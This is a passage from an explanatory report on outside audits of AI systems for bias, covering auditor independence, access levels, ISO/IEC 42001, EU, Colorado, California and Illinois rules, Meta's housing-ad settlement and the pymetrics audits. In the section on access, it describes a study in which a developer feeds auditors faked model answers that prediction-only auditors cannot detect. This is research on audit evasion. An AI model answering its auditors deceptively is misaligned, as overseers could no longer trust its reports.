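Raji and colleagues looked for remedies in other fields, from company accounts to nursing homes and children's toys. Their first recommendation follows the Gujarat trial. They want a regulator or an accrediting body to choose the auditor, or a central fund to pay for the audit, so that the auditor doesn't need to please the company to get the next job. Research on vehicle testing supports this recommendation. Drivers who can choose their own inspectors pick lenient ones, and testing stations with more chances to sell drivers other services pass more cars that should fail.

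They also propose a board to oversee the auditors, modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the US Congress created after the energy company Enron collapsed. Enron had paid Arthur Andersen for both auditing and consulting, and Andersen was afraid of losing such a valuable client. A board for AI could punish auditors who broke the rules and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

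It could also make companies change auditors every few years, though the evidence for this is mixed. One analysis of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that inspectors were more lenient in places they had inspected before. But an auditor who stays longer learns more about the company. A new auditor could need a long time just to understand the data behind housing advertisements on a large platform. Changing auditors often loses the local knowledge that a good bias audit needs, so the context argument has some force here.

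Raji and colleagues suggest a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, like the one that collects reports of side effects from medicines, so that auditors could concentrate on systems that attract many complaints. This would work badly for hiring programs that applicants don't know about. Complaints can also give a misleading picture of who is harmed. For example, people in poorer and minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report problems with their streets. Raman and colleagues propose that suppliers of general-purpose models disclose which customers use them, which would at least help outsiders find where the models are used.

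Each audit should also be limited to a narrow question. An auditor can give a usable answer about whether a platform's advertising breaks a particular part of US housing law, but if the question is only whether there is bias, the auditor has to decide what counts. Narrowing the question partly addresses the objection that outside audits are too vague, but it also means that a system can pass an audit and still have a different problem that the auditor didn't look for.

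Finally, Raji and colleagues want a register of audit results, with at least a summary available to the public or to people who apply for access. The company couldn't edit the report first or use a non-disclosure agreement to keep it secret. To encourage companies to fix problems, a regulator could copy the accounting board, which keeps some of the defects it finds in auditing firms' work private if the firms fix them within 12 months.

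Disclosure also has drawbacks. One study that Raji and colleagues cite found that listed US companies spent an average of $2.2 million to comply with the financial reporting rules brought in after Enron. Restaurant hygiene grades, another form of public audit result, have become inflated and have drawn inspectors away from more serious hazards. Raji and colleagues leave open whether their remedies should come from legislation, regulators or the industry itself, but a company is unlikely to give up choosing its own auditor unless someone requires it to.

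### What auditors can learn from each kind of access

Buolamwini and Gebru could test face analysis programs because the companies sold access to anyone. Outsiders can't buy access to the retailer's hiring program, at least not with the retailer's own settings. An independent auditor might see the program's outputs, the records of its past decisions, or the model's internals and documentation, and each kind of access would support different conclusions.

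An auditor with access only to outputs sends in applications and reads the scores. She can submit the same application twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. If the woman's application gets a lower score, the program is reacting to something it shouldn't. She can also invent thousands of applications and compare the pass rates for men and women. But her results hold only for the applications she invented and the version of the program she tested. They don't cover the real applicants or the recruiters who read the scores.

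Decision records fill that gap. If the retailer gives the auditor a list of every applicant with their sex, score and final result, she can calculate the impact ratio for the whole process. She would see, for instance, if the program had scored men and women evenly but recruiters had then favored one sex. She still wouldn't know why the program gave the scores it did, and she would have to trust that the list was complete. Social scientists who arranged to study Facebook's data received incomplete files after delays, with no clear explanation of what the entries meant.

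Looking inside the model can help explain a gap. The auditor might find that the model deducts points for years out of work, or that its training data came mostly from men's careers. The auditor may also learn from documents whether the developer tried a version with a smaller gap and rejected it, which no test could reveal. In court, that could be evidence that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

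Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them see only what goes into a system and what comes out. They wanted auditors to also have white-box access, which lets them examine and modify the model itself, and outside-the-box access, which covers training data, code and internal test results. An auditor limited to black-box tests can miss rare failures, cannot examine the parts of a system separately, and learns little about how to fix the problems she finds. Casper and colleagues thought companies could protect their secrets by having auditors work on site or through secure connections.

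In November 2026, Goyal and colleagues tested how much an auditor's level of access to a model matters, and found that it made surprisingly little difference for bias. They measured the gap between a model's average predictions for two groups. If each prediction is pass or fail, this is the difference between the groups' selection rates, so the retailer's gap at a cut-off of 70 is 0.1. They trained 1,650 small models with gaps of different sizes, then trained separate neural networks as auditors to estimate those gaps. Each auditor could send a model between 4 and 100 queries. Some received only the model's predictions, while others also received the raw scores behind them or the model's internal calculations.

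More queries reduced the average error in the estimate by 0.04 to 0.10 when the auditing network was reasonably large. A larger network reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, and seeing more of the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense, because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs and the main difficulty is collecting enough of them. In the first section's example, the typical chance gap was about 0.07 with 100 people in each group and would shrink to about 0.007 with 10,000 in each. An auditor who can send in 20,000 invented applications can therefore measure the program's gap on those applications very precisely without reading any code.

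But the company may not answer honestly. In a second experiment, Goyal and colleagues imagined a developer who responds to some queries with the model's answer to a different input, chosen to look plausible. They scored auditors on telling faked answers from honest ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Auditors who saw only the predictions scored about 0.5, no matter how many queries they made or how large their networks were. Seeing the model's raw scores raised their score by 0.08 on average, and seeing its internal layers added roughly another 0.11, which still left them far from reliable.

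These were small artificial models with five inputs each, so the exact figures won't carry over to a commercial hiring program. Better auditing methods might also reveal more with the same access. Even so, the two experiments suggest that an auditor who only wants to measure the size of a gap should ask for many queries or complete records before asking for the code. She also needs some assurance that the answers are real, which she could get by running the program herself or comparing the company's records with the letters that applicants received. NIST tests companies' face recognition models through a software interface that doesn't require the companies to reveal how the models work.

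Access also affects independence. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, studied 12 projects that evaluated AI in African languages or settings, mostly for safety or ability. They asked who had designed each evaluation and who controlled the computers, money and access to models that it needed. In one project, the research community Masakhane designed its own tests in African languages, but ran them on OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' commercial services, with free credits from OpenAI. Adan and colleagues rated the project's independence as partial.

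Only two of the 12 projects earned a high rating, and in both the African teams controlled the resources as well as the design. Teams that controlled only the design never achieved more than partial independence. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this pattern is partly a matter of definition, since they count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. It still shows a weakness in many outside audits of bias. Even if a company doesn't choose or pay the auditor and can't stop her from publishing, it may be able to close her account before she tests the next version.

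Facebook, which owns Instagram, threatened legal action against the German group AlgorithmWatch, and Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups that had investigated it. Raji and colleagues found that auditors in other industries always have some privileged access to confidential information. They consider the lack of such access the most serious weakness in AI auditing, and don't accept trade secrecy as an adequate excuse.

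### Whether an auditing profession exists

Outside audits also need skilled auditors. In one food safety study cited by Raji and colleagues, inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code. A randomised trial found that training and peer review made inspectors more accurate and consistent. Licensing has a weaker record. Stricter licensing of dentists, for example, did not improve average results for patients.

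Raji and colleagues prefer accreditation to a government licence. Under accreditation, a professional body vouches for auditors and can withdraw its approval. This would let the supply of auditors grow faster, and it could include law firms, journalists and public interest groups as well as academics. Raji and colleagues also warn that very detailed rules can lead auditors to check only what the rules list. This is a danger for bias audits, because an auditor could calculate every required ratio correctly and never ask what happens after the program gives its score.

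Brundage and colleagues define frontier AI auditing as rigorous outside checks on the developers of the most capable systems, with secure access to non-public information, and say it "does not yet exist". Most outside evaluators have the same access to these systems as ordinary users. Their contracts with developers are usually confidential, and their assessments can go out of date when a company changes its system.

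Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and a separate body to audit the auditors. They also describe four levels of assurance, ranging from the lowest, where an auditor relies heavily on what the company says about a particular system, to the highest, where the auditor has examined enough of the company to rule out serious deception. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

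Brundage and colleagues' plan covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots, but not bias. It also leaves out companies that only use systems built by others, such as the retailer in the hiring example. The software firm in that example would be left out too, unless it built one of the most capable general-purpose systems. Brundage and colleagues say that particular sectors and deployments need separate checks, but they don't design those checks.

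Good methods are also scarce. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) accepts that outside review could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise. But it warns that evaluations often fail to measure what their designers intend, and that it is hard to predict how people will use a system in different deployments. The second warning resembles the argument for leaving bias checks to the company, but it is also a good reason for outside auditors to study real deployments. They would need the deployer's cooperation or a legal right of access.

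### The new laws in California and Illinois

California enacted AB 1405, a step towards regulating auditors, on September 9, 2026. From January 2029, anyone who conducts a covered AI audit will have to join a public register, according to the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). A covered audit assesses the internal controls or processes a company needs to comply with state law. The public will be able to report misconduct by auditors, and the state can remove offenders from the register.

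To keep auditors independent, the law bars them from reviewing their own work or having a financial interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement. They also may not assign an audit to anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the audited company and had material responsibility for the subject of the audit. Auditors must also report any important gaps in their evidence or access. If this rule had applied to HireVue's audit, ORCAA would have had to report what it was unable to examine.

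But the audited company can still choose and pay the auditor, since the law says that reasonable pay is not in itself a conflict of interest. An earlier version would have stopped auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law stops individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. The auditor must give the report to the company, but there is no general duty to publish it. Registration doesn't involve an examination. Auditors describe their methods and any qualifications, and must follow recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available".

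That qualification reflects a dispute over the bill. At a committee hearing reported by Citizen Portal, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" and objected, much as BSA had in 2023, that standards were missing. A supporter compared registered auditors to the accountants whose work lets people trust company finances. The Chamber's objection is reasonable, but a register could help create standards because it will require auditors to disclose their methods.

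A companion law, SB 813, requires a state agency to work out by January 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations" with proven skill in assessing the risks of AI. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these organisations can accept market-rate fees from the companies they assess, provided that the fee doesn't depend on the result. No company has to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. This gives companies some reason to volunteer for an audit and courts some reason to examine its quality.

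Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of AI models when its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, became law in July 2026, according to DLA Piper (2026). New York City already required outside audits for some hiring tools. The Illinois requirement applies to a few very large companies, those that develop frontier models and had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. From January 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply with the law (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). Violations of the Act can bring fines of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. The law also has rules on what auditors can see and what becomes public (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026).

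These laws will do little about bias for now. The Illinois audits are about catastrophic risks from frontier models, so they won't cover the retailer's use of its hiring program. SB 813 refers to "risks" in general, and the state agency could conceivably include discrimination, but Sen. Jerry McNerney's office presents it as a safety law in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. AB 1405 doesn't name bias either. It would apply to an audit of a company's controls against discrimination if the company needed those controls to comply with state law, but it doesn't require anyone to have an audit.

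## The case for dividing the work between companies, outside reviewers and the law

The work of checking for bias could be divided as it is in company accounting, where staff keep the books, an outside accountant examines them, and the law requires the examination. The British Parliament first required such an examination in 1844, because shareholders needed a way to hold managers to account. With a hiring program, the retailer would test for bias at its own cut-off and on its own applicants, an outsider would check those tests, and the law would require the tests or penalize bad results.

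Dividing the work would use insiders' knowledge of how a system is deployed without relying only on the company's word. It would also cost less than having outsiders repeat every test. But most existing schemes have only some of the parts. Companies that want their AI management certified hire an outside auditor, but usually no law requires it. The EU's AI Act and a 2024 Colorado law created legal duties but left most of the checking to companies. A settlement between Meta and the US Justice Department came closest to the whole arrangement, with numerical targets, an outside reviewer and a court to enforce it.

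### What an auditor inspects under ISO/IEC 42001

The main international standard for process audits of AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in December 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to control its AI. Both developers and deployers can use it.

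If the retailer wanted a certificate, it would first decide which activities the certificate should cover. Senior managers would have to approve an AI policy. Staff would assess the hiring program's risks to the retailer and, separately, its possible effects on applicants and society. An annex lists 38 controls on matters such as the origin and quality of data, the documentation of each system and relations with suppliers. The retailer would record which controls it applies and justify leaving out the rest.

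An outside certification body would then audit the retailer in two stages. Its auditors would first check the documents to see whether the retailer had the policies and assessments it needed. Later they would interview staff and examine sample records to find out whether people followed the policies. They might ask a recruiter what she does when a score looks wrong, then look for a record of the last time it happened. They would also review the retailer's internal audits, the minutes of management reviews and evidence that someone had fixed earlier problems. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit each year.

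Process audits can uncover causes that a comparison of selection rates would miss. If nobody checked whether the training data included enough women, or if any manager could move the cut-off without telling anyone, an auditor could find this out before the program rejected any applicants. Safety engineers audit organisations for a similar reason, since most accidents with engineered systems come from faulty requirements or mishandling and relatively few from a broken part.

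### How a certified company can still have a biased system

ISO/IEC 42001 does not set a maximum gap between groups. Suppose the retailer's policy is to calculate the women's impact ratio every month and investigate if it falls below 0.8. One month the program passes 500 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women. The ratio is exactly 0.8, so nobody investigates, although a gap this large among 2,000 people is almost certainly not due to chance. The auditor sees that staff followed the process by calculating the ratio on time, comparing it with the threshold and filing the result, but the program may still be turning women away for no good reason.

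A good auditor might question the threshold, since the retailer is supposed to evaluate whether its controls work, but the standard contains no number to replace it with. The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that audits are "rituals of verification" that mainly provide comfort.

One remedy is to test some outputs during the process audit. The auditor could recalculate the impact ratio from a sample of the retailer's records, much as a financial auditor rechecks a sample of transactions. That would catch false or careless figures, though not a badly chosen threshold.

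Certification also has the weakness that the Gujarat trial exposed, because the company chooses and pays the certifier. Supervision by accreditation bodies gives some protection against lenient certifiers, as does ISO/IEC 42006, a 2025 companion standard that sets requirements for their competence and impartiality. However, a company with poor practices can choose not to apply for a certificate.

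### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, turns much of this into a legal duty. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if companies or public bodies use them for certain purposes, including hiring, credit scoring, and pricing life and health insurance. The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, examine its training data for possible biases, keep technical documentation and make sure people can oversee it. Before selling the system in the EU, the developer must also complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

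For most high-risk uses, including hiring, the developer does this check itself, under a procedure called internal control that requires no outside reviewer. The software firm behind the retailer's program would confirm that its quality management system complied with the Act. It would also check its technical documentation against the legal requirements, and confirm that its design process and its plans for monitoring the program after sale matched that documentation. Then it would sign a declaration of conformity and add the CE mark, the label manufacturers put on products that meet EU rules.

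Some developers must have their systems assessed by a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Developers of biometric systems, such as facial recognition, need this assessment if they have not fully applied official European technical standards or if no such standards exist. If they have applied the standards, they can choose to assess the systems themselves instead. AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, goes through the usual assessment for that product, which often involves a notified body.

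The Act's preamble gives a practical reason for relying so heavily on developers. Professional certifiers have experience of product safety, but the risks of high-risk AI are different, so legislators limited the certifiers' role "at least in an initial phase". Authorities can check a developer's self-assessment by demanding the documentation and sometimes the source code. They can fine a developer that neglects its duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover (for a large company, whichever is higher). But an authority needs some reason to investigate, and it may have none if the software firm sincerely believes its program is fair and has completed all the paperwork.

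The wrong company is also responsible for checking some kinds of bias. The software firm cannot assess the retailer's cut-off of 70 or its recruiters' habits. The retailer has lighter duties, such as following the developer's instructions, monitoring the program and assigning competent people to oversee it. Before using certain high-risk systems, public bodies, lenders, and life and health insurers must also assess how those systems could affect people's fundamental rights, but an ordinary private employer does not have to.

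### The delay to the EU rules

None of these duties applies to hiring programs yet. The rules for them were due to take effect on August 2, 2026. The European Commission proposed changes to the Act in November 2025, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation dated July 8, then amended the Act and moved the date to December 2, 2027 for hiring, credit and most other listed uses. The date for high-risk AI in regulated products is now August 2, 2028.

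According to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), systems on the market before December 2, 2027 will be exempt from the rules for listed uses unless someone substantially modifies them afterwards. This gives the software firm a reason to launch before that date and avoid substantial changes. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if no one modifies them.

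Orrick reports that difficulties with technical standards helped cause the delay. BSA had used the shortage of standards as an argument against outside audits, but in Europe the same shortage has also held up self-assessment. A company cannot easily certify that it has done enough before the standards are settled.

The amendments do make bias easier to measure. EU privacy law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity, and until now the Act allowed only developers of high-risk systems to process such data to detect and correct bias. The amendments extend this permission to other AI systems and models. A company must show that it strictly needs the data, consider using non-sensitive or synthetic data first, and delete the sensitive data promptly. The amendments don't require companies to look for bias, however.

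### Colorado's duty of care and its repeal

Colorado's 2024 law, Senate Bill 24-205, went further than the EU in one respect by placing heavy duties on deployers as well as developers. Both had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing, loans and health care. The retailer would have needed a risk management programme, which officials could have judged against ISO/IEC 42001 or a similar framework. It would also have needed to complete an impact assessment every year and after any substantial change to the system. If it discovered that the system had discriminated, it would have had to tell the state's attorney general within 90 days.

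A company that met these duties would have been legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. The attorney general could have asked for its assessments, but the law did not require an outside auditor to check them.

The law never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it with SB 26-189, which passed the state Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 14, 2026, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). From January 1, 2027, companies must tell people when they are dealing with a system that materially influences an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain the system's role in plain language. That person can ask for the personal data behind the decision, correct factual errors and request a human review.

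These rights would help a woman the retailer rejected because the program had wrongly recorded a two-year gap in her employment. They would do much less for a woman who really had taken two years off. Her data would be correct, and a recruiter who reconsidered only her application would not learn that the deduction for gaps excludes far more women than men. To find that out, someone has to compare men with women, and the new law doesn't require anyone to do so.

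The privacy group EPIC made a similar criticism. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) regrets the loss of the duty of care, the risk programmes, the impact assessments and the reports to the attorney general. It adds that many of the industries likely to use such systems are exempt, and that individuals cannot sue under the law. (Private lawsuits under existing discrimination law remain possible.)

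Opponents of the 2024 law had reasons beyond the cost of paperwork. When Polis signed it, he objected that it regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent, and feared it would burden companies and discourage innovation. In April 2026 Elon Musk's AI company xAI sued to block it, arguing that parts of it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and the US Justice Department moved to join the case. A company required to prevent unequal results might try to do so by making decisions based on race, which was the problem in the firefighters' case. A duty to test and investigate carries less of this risk, because the company can respond to a gap in results by removing an unnecessary requirement for everyone.

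xAI's suit was still open when Polis signed the replacement law. EPIC expected the new law to make some or all of the claims moot because it removed many of the disputed provisions. By January 1, 2027, when the law takes effect, the attorney general must adopt rules on the explanations companies must give people they reject. Until 2030, the attorney general must also give a company 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected, before taking action.

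The new law makes deployments easier to check in one respect, by requiring developers to give deployers documentation about a system's intended uses, known limitations and categories of training data. Both must also keep records for at least three years. AstraZeneca's auditors could not get that kind of documentation for software the company had bought. But Colorado's 2024 duties never came into force, so there is no evidence from the state on whether compulsory impact assessments reduce bias.

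### The numerical targets for Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, alleging that its advertising algorithms relied partly on characteristics such as race and sex. When a landlord advertises a flat on Facebook, the landlord chooses who is eligible to see the advertisement, but Meta's algorithms determine which of those people actually see it. The suit was the first federal case to challenge algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

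Meta denied wrongdoing but settled the case at once. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), it paid the maximum legal penalty of $115,054 and stopped using a tool that found people similar to an advertiser's existing customers. It also promised to build a variance reduction system (VRS) to make the audience for each housing advertisement more like the eligible population. The two sides had until the end of the year to agree on how well the system had to work. If they failed, the settlement would lapse and the department could go back to court. They agreed in January 2023, after a short extension.

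The system compares two sets of figures. The eligible ratio is a group's share of all the advertisements that eligible users saw on Meta's platforms in the previous 30 days, so people who use Facebook heavily count for more. The delivery ratio is the group's share of the impressions of one particular advertisement, where an impression is a single showing. The gap between them, which the settlement calls variance, is:

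variance = ½ × Σ |eligible ratio − delivery ratio|

The sum runs over the groups. If women's eligible ratio for the flat is 0.5 but they receive 35% of its impressions, the variance is ½ × (0.15 + 0.15) = 0.15. This means 15% of the impressions would have to move from men to women for the split to match the eligible audience. For race, Meta uses four groups and estimates each user's race from their surname and where they live.

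Advertisements on Meta's platforms compete in an automatic auction each time a user could see one. The VRS measures the variance while an advertisement is running, then raises or lowers the advertisement's bids to bring its audience closer to the eligible ratio. The part of the system that adjusts the bids does not receive any individual user's race or sex.

Meta had to keep the variance below 10% for most housing advertisements and below 5% for a smaller share. The outside reviewer, the consultancy Guidehouse, published results for May to August 2024:

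| Limit on variance | Target, ads with at least 300 impressions | Result | Target, ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Each figure is the percentage of advertisements within the limit. Meta beat all eight targets. No comparable figures exist for companies that only promise to treat people fairly.

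### What the outside reviewer could verify

Meta proposed Guidehouse and paid it, but the Justice Department had to approve the choice. The reviewer could not have previously worked for either side on the matter, and had to report to both the government and Meta. These conditions made Guidehouse more independent than an ordinary commissioned auditor, but less independent than the randomly assigned auditors in Gujarat.

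Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024) found no difference between its own calculations and Meta's. This offers limited reassurance because Guidehouse used totals that Meta had supplied for each advertisement, so it would have reproduced any mistake Meta made in counting impressions. Guidehouse used artificial data it had created to test the earlier steps, in which Meta sampled users and estimated their race. It noted that the results were sensitive to how certain Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group. Some samples were also smaller than Meta had requested, and the calculations left out some impressions. Guidehouse judged that none of this affected its conclusion that Meta had complied.

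The settlement let the reviewer, Guidehouse, request any further information it considered necessary, and a court could resolve disputes over access. But Guidehouse ran no test advertisements and received no information about costs, so it could not tell whether the targets helped the people they were meant to help.

### What an independent test found

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, studied this without Meta's cooperation. They bought pairs of identical advertisements and labelled one in each pair as housing, which switched on the VRS. The advertisements were for products such as golf, hair care and university courses, because Meta requires real housing advertisements to carry the label. Each advertisement ran for a day on a budget of $20. The researchers built the audiences from North Carolina voter records,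 which include race and sex.

The researchers ran 36 pairs of advertisements, half to measure race and half to measure sex. Without the VRS, the variance by race was above 10% in all 18 cases. With it, the variance fell below 10% in every case and below 5% in 15 of them. Differences by sex were mostly small even without the VRS. The researchers had to estimate the eligible ratio from the average audience of the VRS advertisements, which probably makes the system look more effective than it is. Still, the VRS clearly had an effect, because it brought advertisements with very different natural audiences close to the same racial mix.

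The VRS advertisements reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each thousand people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, because the system narrows a gap by making the better-served group worse off without helping the other.

The settlement allows this because its targets apply only to each group's share of impressions. Suppose the eligible audience is half men and half women. If 100 men each see an advertisement once and one woman sees it 100 times, men and women each receive half the impressions, and the variance is zero. The targets also count every advertisement equally, whatever its size. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political advertisements, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of the impressions. If housing advertisements follow a similar pattern, Meta could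 meet its 81% target for race without adjusting most impressions. The researchers showed only that the settlement would permit this, not that Meta had done it.

The VRS also has gaps in coverage. Ebadolahi (2025) points out in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* that it does nothing about discrimination based on disability or national origin, or against people in a combination of groups, such as black women. Race and sex have separate targets, so an advertisement could meet both and still reach very few black women. The first audit of face analysis programs found a failure of this kind.

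Fairness did not require levelling down. Imana and colleagues also split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for black men, black women, white men and white women. For the same money, this usually reached more people in every group than the VRS did. Platforms bar advertisers from targeting housing advertisements by race or sex, so advertisers cannot do this themselves, but Meta could do it for them. An outside reviewer with a wider brief might have found this alternative years earlier.

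### Where Meta had no binding target

Meta voluntarily extended the VRS to advertisements for jobs and credit, which allowed Imana and colleagues to compare the same company's work with and without a legal target. They ran the hair product advertisement on three audiences under each label. When they labelled it as housing, black users received about 43–44% of the impressions. With an employment or credit label, the share was 55–60%, close to the 60–65% with no VRS. The variance under those two labels stayed above the 10% limit set for housing.

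This small test covered one advertisement, and Meta may have had technical reasons for the difference. But it is unusually direct evidence on the main dispute, because Meta had the knowledge and software to reduce the gap in all three areas and reduced it properly only where it had agreed on a numerical target with the government.

The parties agreed on the targets more than four years after the housing department filed its complaint in August 2018. The settlement bound only Meta and covered only housing advertisements on its own platforms. A private lawsuit now challenges Meta's delivery of education advertisements, according to Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case*.

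The settlement's four-year term, and the court's orders with it, ended on June 27, 2026. A month earlier, *Into the Unknown* (2026), a paper on unequal delivery of advertisements, still described the VRS as in operation. After the term ended, the Fair Housing Act still prohibited discrimination, but the settlement no longer required Meta to meet the targets or pay anyone to check them.

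## Whether one audit method can serve many deployments

The Meta settlement covered one kind of advertisement on one company's platforms, so the two sides could design a method to fit it. A single method is harder to design for hiring programs, because each employer uses them for its own jobs and applicants. The best evidence on whether it can be done comes from pymetrics, a US firm whose programs screened applicants for more than 150 employers. Its own researchers, a Northeastern University team it paid, and a later academic team all looked for bias in those programs. Only the later team counted how many individual jobs failed the four-fifths rule.

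### How pymetrics built and tested a model

People who applied to a pymetrics client played at least 12 short online games, which measured traits such as planning ability and willingness to take risks. To build a model for a particular job, pymetrics asked at least 50 people already in that job to play the same games. It then trained the model to distinguish these employees' play from that of people in its general database. Applicants who played like the employees got high scores. On average, the models recommended 58% of a job's applicants, and employers usually turned down the rest without looking at their applications.

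*Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) describes how the company pymetrics tried to remove bias from each model before launching it. A data scientist tested the model on a "bias group", usually more than 10,000 past players who had stated their sex and race, with equal numbers from each racial group and each sex. If any group's impact ratio was below 0.8, the data scientist looked for a combination of inputs that did better. If no combination was both fair and accurate enough, pymetrics did not launch a model.

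### The Northeastern audit

Wilson and three colleagues at Northeastern audited this process in the summer of 2020. It was a commissioned audit, though pymetrics paid the university before it saw the results and could not stop the auditors from publishing them. The auditors asked five questions:

1. Did the code calculate the four-fifths rule correctly?
2. Did the models use race or sex as an input?
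3. Could a client trick the system into producing a biased model?
4. Could a careless or malicious employee release one?
5. Did the way pymetrics cleaned its data distort the bias test?

The auditors read the code for seven completed models. Of these, pymetrics chose five at random from its work in the previous six months. The sixth was for a client that had wanted big changes to the bias test. The seventh came with its data, and the auditors spent most of their time on it.

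The code calculated the rule correctly, and the models did not use race or sex. To answer the third question, the auditors posed as a dishonest client, who might, for example, have one employee play the games 50 times and submit the results as if they came from 50 people. They could not get a biased model past the test. On the fourth question, they found that nothing in the software prevented a data scientist from uploading an unchecked model. But pymetrics made the data scientist fill in a checklist of more than 100 questions and had a colleague review it, which the auditors thought was reasonable protection.

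The fifth question concerned missing data. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled in the median value for all players. Some racial groups had more missing data than others, and groups also played differently, so the median could misrepresent some of them. The auditors filled in the missing values in several other ways and reran the bias test. The model still satisfied the four-fifths rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile.

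Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed. But they had agreed in advance not to question the four-fifths rule as the measure of fairness, and not to test combinations of groups, such as black women. They didn't examine whether the games predict job performance, and they left out the yearly checks that pymetrics said it ran on models already in use. At the company's request, they removed the section on model training from the public version of the full report, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues' *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*.

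The auditors saw one weakness that they could not investigate directly. The bias group consisted of people who had applied for other jobs, and they might not resemble applicants for this one, so a model that passed on the bias group could still fail on real applicants.

### How a pooled result can hide bias

Pymetrics' own researchers studied 60 models that the company had built for 26 North American employers and that had scored about 400,000 real applicants. The average impact ratio was 0.93 for black applicants compared with white ones, 0.97 for Hispanic applicants compared with white ones, and 0.98 for women compared with men. They concluded that a model built to reduce disparate impact does reduce it.

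An average of 0.93 is reassuring only if the ratios for individual jobs are close to it. The black–white ratios had a standard deviation of 0.10, so a job just 1.3 standard deviations below the average would fail the four-fifths rule.

Merging the records of different jobs can hide even more. Suppose the retailer uses the same vendor to screen applicants for store manager and shop assistant, and 100 women and 100 men apply for each job.

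| Job | Women passed | Men passed | Lower impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store manager | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 (women) |
| Shop assistant | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (men) |
| Both jobs together | 100 of 200 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |

The pooled ratio is perfect, yet both jobs fail the four-fifths rule. Chance is unlikely to explain either result, since z is about 2.83 for each job. The program favors women for shop assistant jobs, but that does not help a woman who wants to be a store manager.

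Pooling can also produce a gap between men and women that doesn't exist for any single job. Suppose the program passes 80% of both men and women for one job and 20% of both for another. If 80 of 100 men apply for the easier job, 80 of 100 women apply for the harder one, and the rest apply for the other job, the program passes 68 men and 32 women. The pooled impact ratio is 0.47, although the ratio for each job is 1. An auditor who saw only the totals would blame the program for a gap caused by where people applied.

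### What happened at 1,746 positions

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) analyzed the jobs separately. They obtained pymetrics' records from December 2018 to December 2022, covering 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Under the agreement, pymetrics could review the paper for 30 days and remove confidential information, but could not veto the research.

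Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from white people, 56.8% from Hispanic people, 53.3% from Asian people and 52.5% from black people. The pooled impact ratio for black applicants was therefore about 0.90, well above 0.8.

They then compared the groups at each position separately. A position counted as having adverse impact only if the group's ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. Hundreds of tests will produce some false alarms, so they applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which makes the test stricter to keep flukes to at most 5% of the significant results on average.

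| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Positions with enough data to test | 772 | 883 |
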